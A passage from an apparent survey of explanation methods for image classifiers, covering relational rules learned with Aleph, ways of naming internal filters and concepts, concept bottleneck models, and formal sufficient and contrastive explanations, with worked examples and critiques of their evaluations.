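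Towers were harder for Aleph to learn. A tower in these pictures is a blue square with a green and a cyan square stacked on it, in either order. With three cells selected, Aleph's rule required only a cyan square directly on top of another square, and it misclassified two of the 11 training examples. With four cells, the rule required a cyan square somewhere above a blue one. Both rules accept many pictures that don't show a tower, such as one with no green square.

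Swapping two regions of a picture is a good way to test whether their arrangement matters, because the parts stay the same and any change in the score must come from their new positions. But the regions have to be interchangeable, which is easy in a grid and difficult in a photograph. Swapping a window with a door would leave holes in the picture, which Rabold names as a limitation of the method.

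### Correct and scrambled faces

In their 2020 paper, Rabold and his co-authors looked for rules that describe a whole network. They made a collection of collages called Picasso. For each collage, they painted over the features of a face and pasted on two eyes, a nose and a mouth from photographs, in either the correct arrangement or a scrambled one. Because the correct faces are collages too, a network shouldn't be able to identify the scrambled ones from traces of pasting.

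The researchers trained three convolutional networks, VGG16, AlexNet and ResNeXt-50, on 18,002 of these pictures. Each network classified more than 99 per cent of 1,998 test pictures correctly.

To write the background facts, the researchers needed the position of each part. They chose "eye", "nose" and "mouth" as concepts in advance and trained a small detector for each on the activations of a layer in the network, using pictures with the parts marked. They took the midpoint of the detected region as the part's position. One part counts as above another if it is higher up and not too far to the side. The definition of "left of" is similar, so a part can be both above another and to the left of it.

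Aleph learned from 100 of the test pictures, 50 with each label. The researchers chose those for which the network's score was closest to the boundary between the two labels. For VGG16, Aleph found one rule:

| Part of the rule | In words |
|---|---|
| `face(F) :-` | Picture F shows a correct face if |
| `contains(F, A), isa(A, nose)` | it contains a part A, which is a nose, |
| `contains(F, B), isa(B, mouth)` | and a part B, which is a mouth, |
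| `top_of(A, B)` | the nose is above the mouth, |
| `contains(F, C), top_of(C, A)` | and some part C is above the nose. |

The rule doesn't name part C, but C can only be an eye. A collage has two places for parts at the top, one in the middle and one at the bottom. In the rule, the nose has a part above it and the mouth below it, so the nose must be in the middle and the mouth at the bottom. That leaves the two top places for the eyes.

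Rabold and colleagues compared the rules' labels with the networks' labels on all 1,998 test pictures:

| Network | Agreement fidelity | Pictures with different labels | Conditions besides having a nose and a mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 99.60% | 8 | nose above mouth, another part above nose |
| AlexNet | 99.05% | 19 | a part that is above both and to the left of the nose |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.75% | 5 | same as for VGG16 |

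The 1,998 pictures include the 100 that Aleph learned from, but this hardly affects the figures. Even if all eight of VGG16's disagreements were among the other 1,898, agreement on those pictures would be 99.58 per cent.

A bigger limitation is that the collages vary little. There are only 12 ways to put two interchangeable eyes, a nose and a mouth into four places, and most of them probably appeared among Aleph's 100 pictures. The test therefore provides little evidence about new arrangements. The networks were also right about almost every picture, so any correct definition of a face would agree with them almost as often, whatever the networks relied on. A network could, for example, check for a nose in the centre and a mouth near the bottom without comparing their positions.

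AlexNet's rule is harder to understand than it looks, because it doesn't require the nose to be above the mouth. If the two swapped places, the left eye would still be above both. Such a face probably fails the rule only because the eye is then too far above the nose to count as left of it, which readers would miss if they didn't know the exact definition of "left of".

Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts they chose may not match the features the networks use. A detector can show that a layer contains information about noses, but not that later layers use it. Unlike LIME-Aleph, their 2020 method also doesn't test whether moving a part changes the label.

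### CoReX

CoReX, the method of Finzel and colleagues, finds its concepts in the network instead of starting from a list. It uses concept relevance propagation, an extension of LRP that produces a separate heatmap for each filter in a chosen layer by blocking the layer's other filters. CoReX treats every filter in the last convolutional layer as a possible concept, which gives 512 concepts for VGG16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50.

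For each image, a program keeps the filters whose relevance is above a threshold and outlines the region each one highlights. It records how the regions are positioned relative to each other, for example whether one is above, inside or close to another. It also records whether each filter counted for or against the label. Aleph then learns rules from these facts and the labels the network assigned.

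Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on four tasks:

- correct and scrambled faces from the Picasso collection, with 250 pictures of each kind from the training set and 250 from the test set
- photographs of women and men from a collection called Adience, with 200 of each
- 161 teapots and 170 vases from ImageNet
- cancerous and healthy colon tissue from a collection called PathMNIST, with about 250 training pictures of each.

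The classifier was a ResNet-50 for the tissue and a VGG16 for everything else. (The researchers also asked four bird experts to rank different kinds of explanation, which is a test of readability.)

The learned rules refer to filters by number until someone names the filters. The teapot rule that covers the most pictures, "teapot if concept 27 is above concept 311", applies to 97 of the 161 teapots.

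### How much CoReX's agreement figures show

Agreement fidelity ranged from 0.986 to 1.00. However, Finzel and colleagues appear to have learned separate rules for the training and test pictures and scored each rule set on the pictures it was learned from. If so, no rule set was tested on new pictures, although the network had not seen the test pictures during training. Aleph searches for rules that cover every positive example and no negative one, so the rules could score this well and still fail on other pictures.

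The face rules suggest that this risk is real. In the 2020 experiment, a single rule described almost all the correct faces. CoReX's most general rule for the training faces covers only 44 of the 257 pictures that the network labelled correct, and 89 pictures each match a combination of rules that no other picture matches. Aleph's default settings, which CoReX used, may be partly responsible, because they limit a rule to four literals (a conclusion and three conditions). The 2020 rule for VGG16 had seven conditions.

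Finzel and colleagues see an advantage in Aleph's strictness, because the rules have to account for the network's mistakes and can reveal odd features. In one case, a rule for "female" relied on an artefact at the border of a picture. When the researchers prohibited this concept, Aleph found other rules that covered all the same pictures except the one with the artefact. The new explanation is tidier, but the network hasn't changed and may still respond to the border.

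The results also depend on the program that learns the rules. Finzel and colleagues repeated the experiments with Popper, a newer ILP program, which they stopped after 30 minutes per run. Agreement on the faces was only 0.85 to 0.89. For teapots, Popper reached perfect agreement with two different search settings, but one rule set used 3 filters and the other used 370. Agreement is therefore no reason to prefer either set as an account of what the network relies on.

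A relational rule also does not prove that the arrangement matters. Many of the pictures labelled "female" fit the relation "eyes above smiling mouth", but the eyes are above the mouth in any upright face. The smile more likely separates the classes. The relation can still be useful to Aleph because the background facts include only filters above the relevance threshold, so a rule about two filters also requires that both were relevant to the label. The same may be true of the tissue pictures, where a leading rule requires one concept to be at the bottom right of another, although tissue has no natural top or bottom. Another leading rule for cancer requires only one concept to be present.

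### Masking the concepts in the rules

Finzel and colleagues also tested whether the network relies on the filters that appear in the rules. They masked all filters below the relevance threshold by setting their output to zero, and measured the network's F1 score. This score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of pictures given a class label that belong to the class) and recall (the share of pictures in the class that get the label). The researchers then masked the filters in the rules as well. The score should fall further if the network relies on them.

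| Rules for | Agreement fidelity | Filters in the rules | F1, irrelevant filters masked | F1, rule filters masked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct faces, training | 0.986 | 44 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Correct faces, test | 0.998 | 31 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Women, training | 1.000 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Women, test | 0.998 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Men, training | 1.000 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Teapots, training | 0.997 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
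| Cancerous tissue, training | 1.000 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Cancerous tissue, test | 0.998 | 7 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The score for faces dropped sharply. Even the 0.67 on the test faces is no better than the network would get by labelling every picture "correct", since half of the pictures are correct faces. In the other tasks the score fell slightly or not at all. Finzel and colleagues concede that the results don't fully support their hypothesis, but consider the support strong overall. They argue that the other relevant filters can't fully make up for the missing ones.

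When the researchers masked the 10 filters in the teapot rules, VGG16 still labelled every picture correctly. The threshold had removed only 14 of the network's 512 filters, so 488 relevant ones remained, and these were evidently enough to recognise teapots. The rules match the network's labels on 99.7 per cent of these pictures, even though the network can classify them without any of the filters in the rules.

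The result for faces is also hard to interpret, because Finzel and colleagues report no control in which they masked the same number of other relevant filters. In the training experiment, 304 relevant filters did not appear in the rules. If masking 44 of those at random left the score near 0.99, that would be good evidence that the rules contained the important ones. If the score fell to 0.30 again, the network would be sensitive to losing that many relevant filters at once, whether or not they appeared in the rules.

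Even with that control, masking would test only the parts named in a rule. Setting a "nose" filter to zero removes its response everywhere in the picture, so the result can't show whether the network's output depends on the nose being above the mouth. Testing that would require moving the nose while keeping it in the picture, as LIME-Aleph does with coloured squares.

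## Giving internal features human names

Readers can't tell what CoReX's rule "teapot if concept 27 is above concept 311" means until someone names the two filters it refers to. A name may not match what the filter detects, and even a correct name doesn't show whether later layers use the filter's response.

### Overlap with annotated masks

The simplest way to name a filter is to look at the pictures that activate it most, as Townsend and colleagues did for ERIC. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this with Broden, a collection of pictures in which people have marked 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each filter, a program finds the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of its activations exceed. It enlarges the feature map to the size of the picture, marks the area above the threshold, and compares this area with each concept's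 outline:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

This score is the intersection over union from the localisation tests for heatmaps. Here M is the marked area, L is the area of the concept, and the sums run over the pictures. The filter gets the name of the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since if M and L each cover 100 pixels, they need to share only 8 (8 / 192 is about 0.042).

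Human raters looked at the image patches that activated each filter most strongly and judged whether the filter's name fitted most of them. In the last convolutional layer of one network, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names and 91 per cent of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic names, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there. A filter can't get the right name if it responds to something missing from Broden.

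NeSyFOLD's labelling step is similar, but it uses only the ten pictures with the highest norm for each filter. Padalkar and colleagues call their score an intersection over union too, although it divides by the highlighted pixels alone:

score = highlighted pixels that show the concept / all highlighted pixels

This favours large objects. Suppose a filter highlights 100 pixels of a bathroom, of which 60 show the wall and 30 show a mirror:

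| Concept | Pixels in the picture | Highlighted pixels | NeSyFOLD's score | True intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wall | 1,000 | 60 | 0.60 | 60 / 1,040 = 0.06 |
| mirror | 40 | 30 | 0.30 | 30 / 110 = 0.27 |

NeSyFOLD's score labels the filter "wall", while the true intersection over union labels it "mirror". "Mirror" fits better because the filter covers most of the mirror and little of the wall.

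The program adds up each concept's scores over the ten pictures and normalises the totals. A setting called the margin then determines how many concepts go into the name. If the totals are 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, a margin of 0.1 produces the name "cabinets1 door1", and a margin of 0.05 produces "cabinets1". (The numbers distinguish filters that share a name.)

To check the names, Padalkar and colleagues looked at the area each filter highlighted in test pictures that the rules had classified correctly. They counted a name as correct if the area showed at least one of its concepts. The success rate necessarily rose with the margin, because a name with more concepts is easier to satisfy. But a rule about "cabinets or a door" is also less specific than a rule about cabinets.

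Neither naming method uses the class score, so the names describe what a filter responds to, not how the network uses the response. In NeSyFOLD, a filter's name may not even describe the responses that matter for the rules, because the name is based on the ten strongest responses, while the filter counts as active in the rules at a much lower level.

### Concepts spread over several filters

A concept may also involve more than one filter. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) trained a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer to outline each concept. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7 per cent of 682 concepts. When the task was only to detect whether a concept was present, it did at least as well for 88.1 per cent. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training pictures and very small objects.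 About eight filters were enough to outline parts of objects, and about 16 were enough for whole objects.

Single filters often failed on ordinary examples. In many pictures of dogs, the best "dog" filter had no activation above its threshold, so it marked nothing. One filter can also respond to several concepts, as filter 66 did to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

Single filters are easier to name than arbitrary mixtures of filters. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 filters of a layer with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that the next layer could undo, so the network could still compute the same labels. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent. So a filter often corresponds to a concept people can name, but it rarely holds everything the network has computed about that concept. This matters most for rules with negative conditions. "No bathtub"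 in a NeSyFOLD rule means only that one filter is inactive, and other filters may be responding to a bathtub.

### Directions learned from example pictures

If a concept involves many filters, it makes more sense to name a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each number in the layer. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user collects pictures of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. In some experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. A program records a layer's activations for both sets and fits a linear classifier that separates them. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept's direction v.

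The program then tests how the network's score for a class, such as "zebra", reacts to a small step in that direction:

S = ∇h · v

Here ∇h is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. For example, suppose the layer has two units, the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations slightly in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

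Unlike mask overlap, the TCAV score measures something about the classifier, because it uses the gradient of the class score. It also has the gradient's weaknesses, including saturation. And it ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the class score very slightly in every picture gets the highest possible TCAV score.

The name is less reliable, because it comes only from the choice of example pictures. Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of pictures produces a direction. They therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures for comparison, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. This removes directions without a stable effect, but it can't show whether the "striped" pictures had something else in common, such as fabric. When the researchers learned a direction from pictures of chief executives and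 used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, apparently because the direction had more to do with suits than with being a chief executive.

### Concepts found by factorising activations

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. CRAFT and similar methods instead search the activations for recurring patterns. As Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, they use non-negative matrix factorisation:

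A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each row of A holds the activations for one picture of a class. Each column of W is a concept direction, and U gives the amount of each concept in each picture. Suppose a layer has three filters and the two concept directions are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A picture with activations (4, 2, 0) then contains two units of the first concept, and one with activations (2, 2, 3) contains one unit of each. The program has to find both U and W from the activations alone. Neither matrix may contain negative numbers, so concepts can add to each other but not cancel out.

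Researchers can check how much the factorisation has lost by running the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network. When Akash and colleagues tested CRAFT on 500 ImageNet classes, the network gave the same label with the rebuilt activations as with the originals for 97.6 per cent of pictures.

These concepts come from the network itself, but they have numbers instead of names. Someone has to look at the highlighted regions and decide what they have in common, which may not be obvious. In pictures of electric guitars, for example, the leading concept from FACE, a related method, highlighted a different part of the guitar in each picture.

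### Captions for filters

Models trained on pictures and text can supply names without annotated masks. CLIP converts a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Grounding DINO draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase. MILAN writes a short description of the image regions that most strongly activate a filter.

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, use MILAN to explain individual classifications. They select the ten most influential filters with layer-wise relevance propagation, describe them with MILAN, and use a language model to turn the descriptions and the locations where the filters respond into a paragraph. Part of one explanation is that the network chose "lakeside" because it detected water in the lower half of the picture.

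In a test of faithfulness, people read an explanation and chose up to five matching filters from a list of MILAN's descriptions. Switching off these filters changed the network's label in 66 per cent of cases. The figure was about 20 per cent for explanations from two systems that don't analyse the classifier's filters. This is good evidence that the explanations point to filters the network uses, but it doesn't show that the names are right, because the explanation and the list used the same descriptions. If MILAN had wrongly named a filter "clocks", that name would have appeared in both places and readers would still have found the filter.

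A second experiment depended more on the names. People covered the parts of the image that the explanation mentioned, up to half of the image, and the classifier's label changed in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 50 and 60 per cent for the other two systems. However, these explanations also show where each filter responded, so people could often have covered the right area even if the name was wrong.

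### Post-hoc concept bottleneck models

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model uses named directions to assign the label. It has three parts:

1. A trained network, which stays frozen, converts the picture into activations.
2. A projection converts the activations into one score per concept, such as "yellow belly" or "black crown". It is usually a table of weights with one direction per concept.
3. A simple classifier, often a weighted sum, computes the label from the concept scores alone.

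The concept directions can come from a separate collection of annotated pictures such as Broden. CLIP or Grounding DINO can also label the concepts in the task's own pictures, and the projection then learns to reproduce these labels. Developers have usually judged such models by how accurately they classify pictures. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that this accuracy reveals almost nothing about whether the concept scores measure the concepts they are named after.

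They first replaced the concept directions with random ones and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random "concepts" and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Models with real concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random ones. The results on three other datasets were similar.

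Random directions work because they preserve information. Suppose the activations are two numbers, a and b, and two random concepts have the scores 0.6a + 0.8b and 0.8a − 0.6b. Anyone who knows the weights can solve these two equations for a and b, and a trained classifier can learn to do the equivalent. Real networks have many more activations, but these tend to vary together, so there can be enough random scores even when there are far fewer of them than activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that exact recovery is possible if the activations lie in a flat subspace with no more dimensions than there are concepts. The final classifier can then reach the original network's accuracy, whatever the scores are named.

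### Feeding the concepts to the correct rule

To test the concept scores directly, the researchers used Elements, a set of artificial pictures in which every object has a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. After training each model, they replaced its final classifier with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes. If the score for "striped" really tracks stripes, the correct rule should work. These are some of the results:

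| Source of the concepts | Accuracy of the concept scores | Accuracy with the trained classifier | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Very different pictures, true labels | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Pictures from the task, 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Pictures from the task, CLIP's labels | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
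| Pictures from the task, Grounding DINO's labels | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Random guessing would give 0.028, so the concept scores from the model with Grounding DINO's labels were almost useless to anyone who assumed they measured the concepts they were named after. The model still classified the pictures perfectly because its classifier had learned to infer the right class from scores that were wrong in consistent ways.

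A high score such as Grounding DINO's 0.85 for the individual concepts is easy to reach when most concepts are absent from most pictures. If each picture shows 3 out of 12 concepts, a model that never detects anything is right 75 per cent of the time. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO often failed to detect the concepts. They attribute this to its training on natural photographs, which look very different from coloured shapes on a white background. Its labels would probably be better on ordinary photographs, so the 0.04 is not typical.

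In the second row of the table, the labels were correct but the pictures were unsuitable. The projection learned "striped" from abstract patterns and identified new patterns of that kind with 98 per cent accuracy, but the direction didn't carry over to single striped objects. This problem can be detected without concept labels for the task. The researchers trained a program to distinguish the two kinds of picture by their activations, and converted its error rate ε into a distance, 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 if the program does no better than chance and 2 if it is always right. The correlation between this distance and the loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 over pairs of Elements datasets, and above 0.85 in a similar comparison of bird photographs with Broden.

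### Why random errors cancel out

A quarter of the labels in the third row were wrong, yet the model was nearly perfect. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain this with a condition that should hold for every activation fⱼ:

average of (given label − true label) × fⱼ = 0

If the product of the labelling error and an activation averages zero across the pictures, the errors don't pull the learned direction towards that activation or away from it. Suppose there are 100 pictures, 50 of which show water, and 20 of those also show a boat. One activation is 1 when there is water and 0 otherwise. A labeller that reports a boat whenever it detects water makes 30 errors, each of them +1 in a picture where the activation is 1, so the average product is 30 / 100 = 0.30. The projection then learns to detect water under the label "boat". More pictures labelled in the same way would not help, because they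 would contain the same error.

Suppose instead that a random 30 per cent of the labels are wrong. Among the 30 pictures with water but no boat, about 9 have an error of +1. Among the 20 with a boat, about 6 have an error of −1. The average is (9 − 6) / 100 = 0.03, a tenth of what it was. It isn't zero because a picture with a boat can only have an error in one direction. But 70 per cent of the labels are still right, both for pictures with a boat and for those without. The errors make the concept scores less extreme, but the scores still tend to fall on the same side of the halfway point.

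Errors in the labels from CLIP, Grounding DINO and DINOv3 (a newer vision model) all correlated with the network's activations, both on Elements and on bird photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest using the average correlation to choose between labellers, but their results give little support for this. Grounding DINO had the lowest correlation, 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, but it did by far the worst with the correct rule.

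Schmalwasser and colleagues call a projection faithful if its scores match the concepts present in the image. This tests whether the names describe the image correctly, not whether the original network uses the concepts. The final classifier uses the concept scores, but it is a new classifier.

### Fixing the names first

Akash and colleagues try to get named concepts from a network without replacing any part of it. Their method, language-anchored decomposition (LAD), starts with the names, whereas CRAFT finds concepts first and leaves the naming for later. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. A program makes copies of the picture, each with a small red circle at a different grid position, and CLIP measures how well each copy matches each phrase, which produces a map for every phrase. The program fixes these maps as the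 amounts U in the factorisation and looks only for the directions W that best rebuild the network's activations at each position. To explain a new picture, it keeps W fixed and calculates the amounts from the network's activations, without CLIP.

The researchers tested the concepts by adding them to the activations or removing them in order of importance. Higher scores are better in both tests. These are the results for 500 ImageNet classes:

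| Method | Named concepts | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | yes | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | no | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | no | 0.918 | 0.808 |

LAD's directions affect the network's labels about as much as those of the best method that doesn't name its directions. On photographs of the retina, LAD scored 0.954 in the deletion test, ahead of FACE at 0.863. When the researchers let the program learn the amounts freely instead of fixing them to CLIP's maps, the ImageNet deletion score fell to 0.507. They conclude that language steers the method towards directions the classifier uses. That may be true of this factorisation, but FACE and CRAFT both score far above 0.507 without using language.

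None of these figures measures whether the names are correct. If someone swapped "pointy ears" and "whiskers" after the directions had been learned, every insertion and deletion score would stay the same. The names depend on CLIP's maps, which can contain systematic errors. If CLIP's map for "boat" highlights water, the program will search for a direction that matches water, and removing that direction may well change the label. Akash and colleagues argue that the fitting step suppresses concepts that don't match the network's activations. This would remove concepts the network doesn't represent, but it wouldn't remove a misnamed concept that matches something the network does represent.

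LAD is also limited by its list of phrases, because a language model asked about horses is unlikely to propose "copyright tag". If a network relied on such a tag, LAD would have to rebuild the tag's activations from the directions it had, and the explanation might attribute the tag's influence to "grassy field". A test on pictures with known concepts, like the one with Elements, would show how often LAD's names are wrong.

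### Expert rules beside the classifier

FLUENT, which Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) present in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, starts with rules written by experts. One rule describes a green metallic sweat bee as having a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs. One set of predictors learns to detect these concepts, and a separate predictor learns the species. Both work on features from the same pretrained network. FLUENT then selects the rule that best fits all the predictions, taking into account how often each predictor is wrong:

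weight of a rule = P(predicted label | rule's class) × Σ Π P(predicted concept | true concept) × P(true concept)

The product runs over the concepts in the rule, and the sum runs over all combinations of true concepts that satisfy it. Suppose two kinds of bee are equally common, and the only rules are "hairy-leg bee if there is dense leg hair" and "green bee if there is none". The classifier labels 70 per cent of green bees and 40 per cent of hairy-leg bees "green bee". The concept predictor predicts dense hair for 90 per cent of bees that have it and 20 per cent of those that don't. If an image is labelled "green bee" and the predictor predicts dense hair, the weights are 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18 for the hairy-leg rule and 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.07 for the green rule. FLUENT therefore selects the hairy-leg rule to accompany the label "green bee".

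In the experiments, the selected rule often belonged to a different class from the one the classifier predicted. On artificial pictures, a classifier built on ResNet-50 was right for 39.0 per cent of pictures, while the selected rule belonged to the right class for 85.3 per cent. The two must have disagreed on at least 46.3 per cent of pictures, so the rules' agreement fidelity was at most 53.7 per cent. On bees, a classifier built on a newer network, ConvNeXt V2, was right 99.7 per cent of the time and the rules 85.8 per cent, so they disagreed on at least 13.9 per cent of pictures.

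Mirhaji and colleagues say that the selected rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal reasoning. The names in the rule describe the bee, and a classifier that recognised the species from the flower it was sitting on could receive the same rule. That may be acceptable for someone learning to identify bees. To illustrate a feature the bee lacks, such as a fuzzy body, FLUENT shows a similar picture of a bee that has it.

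How well the rules describe individual bees is less certain. The researchers assumed that every bee of a class shows the same features and did not check each photograph, although pollen or leg hair may be hidden in some. They also used the test pictures when estimating the predictors' error rates, so the results on bees may look better than they would on new photographs.

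## Logical explanations computed from the classifier itself

Rules learned from examples can match nearly all of a classifier's labels and still rely on different evidence, as the CoReX rules for teapots did. Another group of methods starts from one picture and its label, and tests logical statements such as "these parts are enough for this label" by running or analysing the classifier itself rather than imitating it.

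### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of features that fixes the label. As long as these features keep their values, the label stays the same whatever the other features are:

label(z) = label(x) for every z that agrees with x on the set

Here x is the original picture and z is any other possible picture. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose change can alter the label while all other features stay the same. Both kinds of reason must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set would be enough. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) call the two kinds abductive and contrastive explanations.

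Suppose a classifier uses three yes-or-no features and gives the label "teapot" if there is a spout and also a handle or a lid:

| Spout | Handle | Lid | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | teapot |
| yes | yes | no | teapot |
| yes | no | yes | teapot |
| yes | no | no | vase |
| no | yes or no | yes or no | vase |

For a picture with all three parts, "spout and handle" is a sufficient reason, because the label is "teapot" with or without a lid. "Spout and lid" is another. The spout alone isn't enough, because the label is "vase" if both other parts are missing. The contrastive reasons are "spout", because removing it always gives "vase", and "handle and lid", because removing both changes the label but removing only one of them doesn't.

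Every sufficient reason shares at least one part with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, changing only the parts in the contrastive reason could change the label while leaving the sufficient reason intact, which is impossible because a sufficient reason guarantees the label. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a part with every contrastive reason, and vice versa, so either list determines the other. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), it is often faster to find the contrastive reasons and derive the shortest sufficient reason from them than to search for it directly.

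These reasons can express things that a heatmap can't. If a classifier needs both a spout and a handle, a picture with both has one sufficient reason, "spout and handle". If either part is enough, the picture has two, "spout" and "handle", even though each part's Shapley value is ½ in both cases. A reason can also include the absence of a part. For a picture with a handle and a lid but no spout, the classifier in the table outputs "vase", and the only sufficient reason is "no spout".

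### Checking every possible picture

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. If each number can take 256 values, letting one pixel vary means checking about 17 million pictures, and letting two vary means checking about 280 trillion.

Verification programs avoid testing images one by one by calculating the range of values each unit can take. If one input to a unit lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and another between 0 and 0.1, their difference must lie between 0.1 and 0.4. If the lowest possible "teapot" score is above the highest possible "vase" score, the label is certain. If the ranges overlap, the program has to split the problem into smaller cases, and a large network can require an enormous number of them. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly, although *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026)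 reports rapid progress in verification programs.

The usual way to find a minimal set is to start with all features fixed and free them one at a time, checking each time whether the label could change and fixing the feature again if it could. When each pixel is a feature, this takes 50,176 checks per photograph.

The checks are easier if they cover only pictures close to the original, as in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) and *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024). If no pixel may change by more than 0.1, a pixel with the value 0.5 can vary between 0.4 and 0.6, and the guarantee doesn't cover a picture in which it is black. If no change that small alters the label, the minimal sufficient reason is the empty set, which is correct but doesn't help anyone understand the classification.

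Without a limit on how the free pixels can change, the guarantee has to hold even if they contain noise, another object or a pattern designed to fool the network. An exact sufficient reason for a large network would therefore probably include most of the photograph. A small set might not be readable either, because a few hundred scattered pixels can be enough to guarantee the label "teapot" without showing a spout or anything else a person could name.

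Paul and colleagues reduce the number of pixels that must be searched for an explanation in systems that combine a network with symbolic rules. In one example, the network reads the digits of two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and a rule decides whether the first number is greater. The first digits of the two numbers are enough to answer "no", because a three-digit binary number that starts with 0 is at most 3 and one that starts with 1 is at least 4. The program therefore looks for sufficient pixels only in these two digits and ignores the other four. An ordinary image classifier doesn't end in such a rule, so its pixels can't be divided this way.

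### Guarantees from samples

Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) requires the label to stay the same in most sampled pictures instead of all possible ones. The program looks for a small set of super-pixels, called an anchor. It keeps these super-pixels, covers the rest of the photograph with parts of other images, and runs the classifier. The anchor's precision is the share of altered pictures that keep the original label. Because the program estimates precision from a limited sample, it can guarantee a minimum precision only with a certain probability, for example a precision of at least 0.95 with 95 per cent confidence.

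An anchor's precision depends on how the program fills in the rest of the picture. In the three-part example, suppose the anchor is "spout", and the handle and the lid each appear independently in half of the sampled pictures. Both are missing in a quarter of the pictures, so the precision is 0.75. If each part appears in 90 per cent of the pictures, both are missing in only 1 per cent and the precision is 0.99. If the required precision is 0.95, "spout" fails in the first case and passes in the second, although the classifier is the same. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) defines a similar probabilistic version of a contrastive reason as a set of features whose change alters the label with more than a chosen probability.

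Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, start from an existing heatmap and use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from past examples. With a confidence level of 95 per cent, the method works as follows:

1. For each picture in a calibration set, find the highest threshold at which the pixels that score above it are enough for the original label. The mean colour replaces all other pixels.
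2. Choose a common threshold that is no higher than the individual thresholds of about 95 per cent of these pictures.
3. In a new picture, keep the pixels that score above the common threshold.

The kept region should then preserve the label in at least 95 per cent of new pictures, if they come from the same source as the calibration pictures. This figure is an average over many pictures, so it doesn't give the probability for any particular one. The result also applies to only one replacement value, the mean colour. Alkhatib and Lowry describe the region as sufficient "regardless of the information carried by the excluded features", which is a stronger claim than this test can support.

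The proof also relies on the unstated assumption that a sufficient region stays sufficient when it grows. Suppose the top 10 per cent of a heatmap is enough for "teapot", but the top 30 per cent includes a flower pattern that changes the label to "vase". The program records the threshold for 10 per cent as a success, but a lower common threshold that includes the flower pattern then gives the wrong label.

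This may be one reason the measured results sometimes fell short of 95 per cent. The researchers also tried a version that keeps or removes whole super-pixels. On five image collections, this version preserved the label in about 90 to 100 per cent of pictures, depending on the collection and the attribution method, whereas the figure for single pixels was as low as 79 per cent. The super-pixel regions can be too large to be useful. With FastSHAP, a network trained to estimate Shapley values quickly, they covered on average 24 per cent of the picture for ten kinds of animal but 95 per cent for 102 kinds of flower.

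### Reasons made of concepts

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, May 2026) uses concepts such as "wheel" or "forest" instead of pixels. A set of concepts is a sufficient reason if erasing all other concepts from the network's activations leaves the label unchanged, and a contrastive reason if erasing the set itself changes the label.

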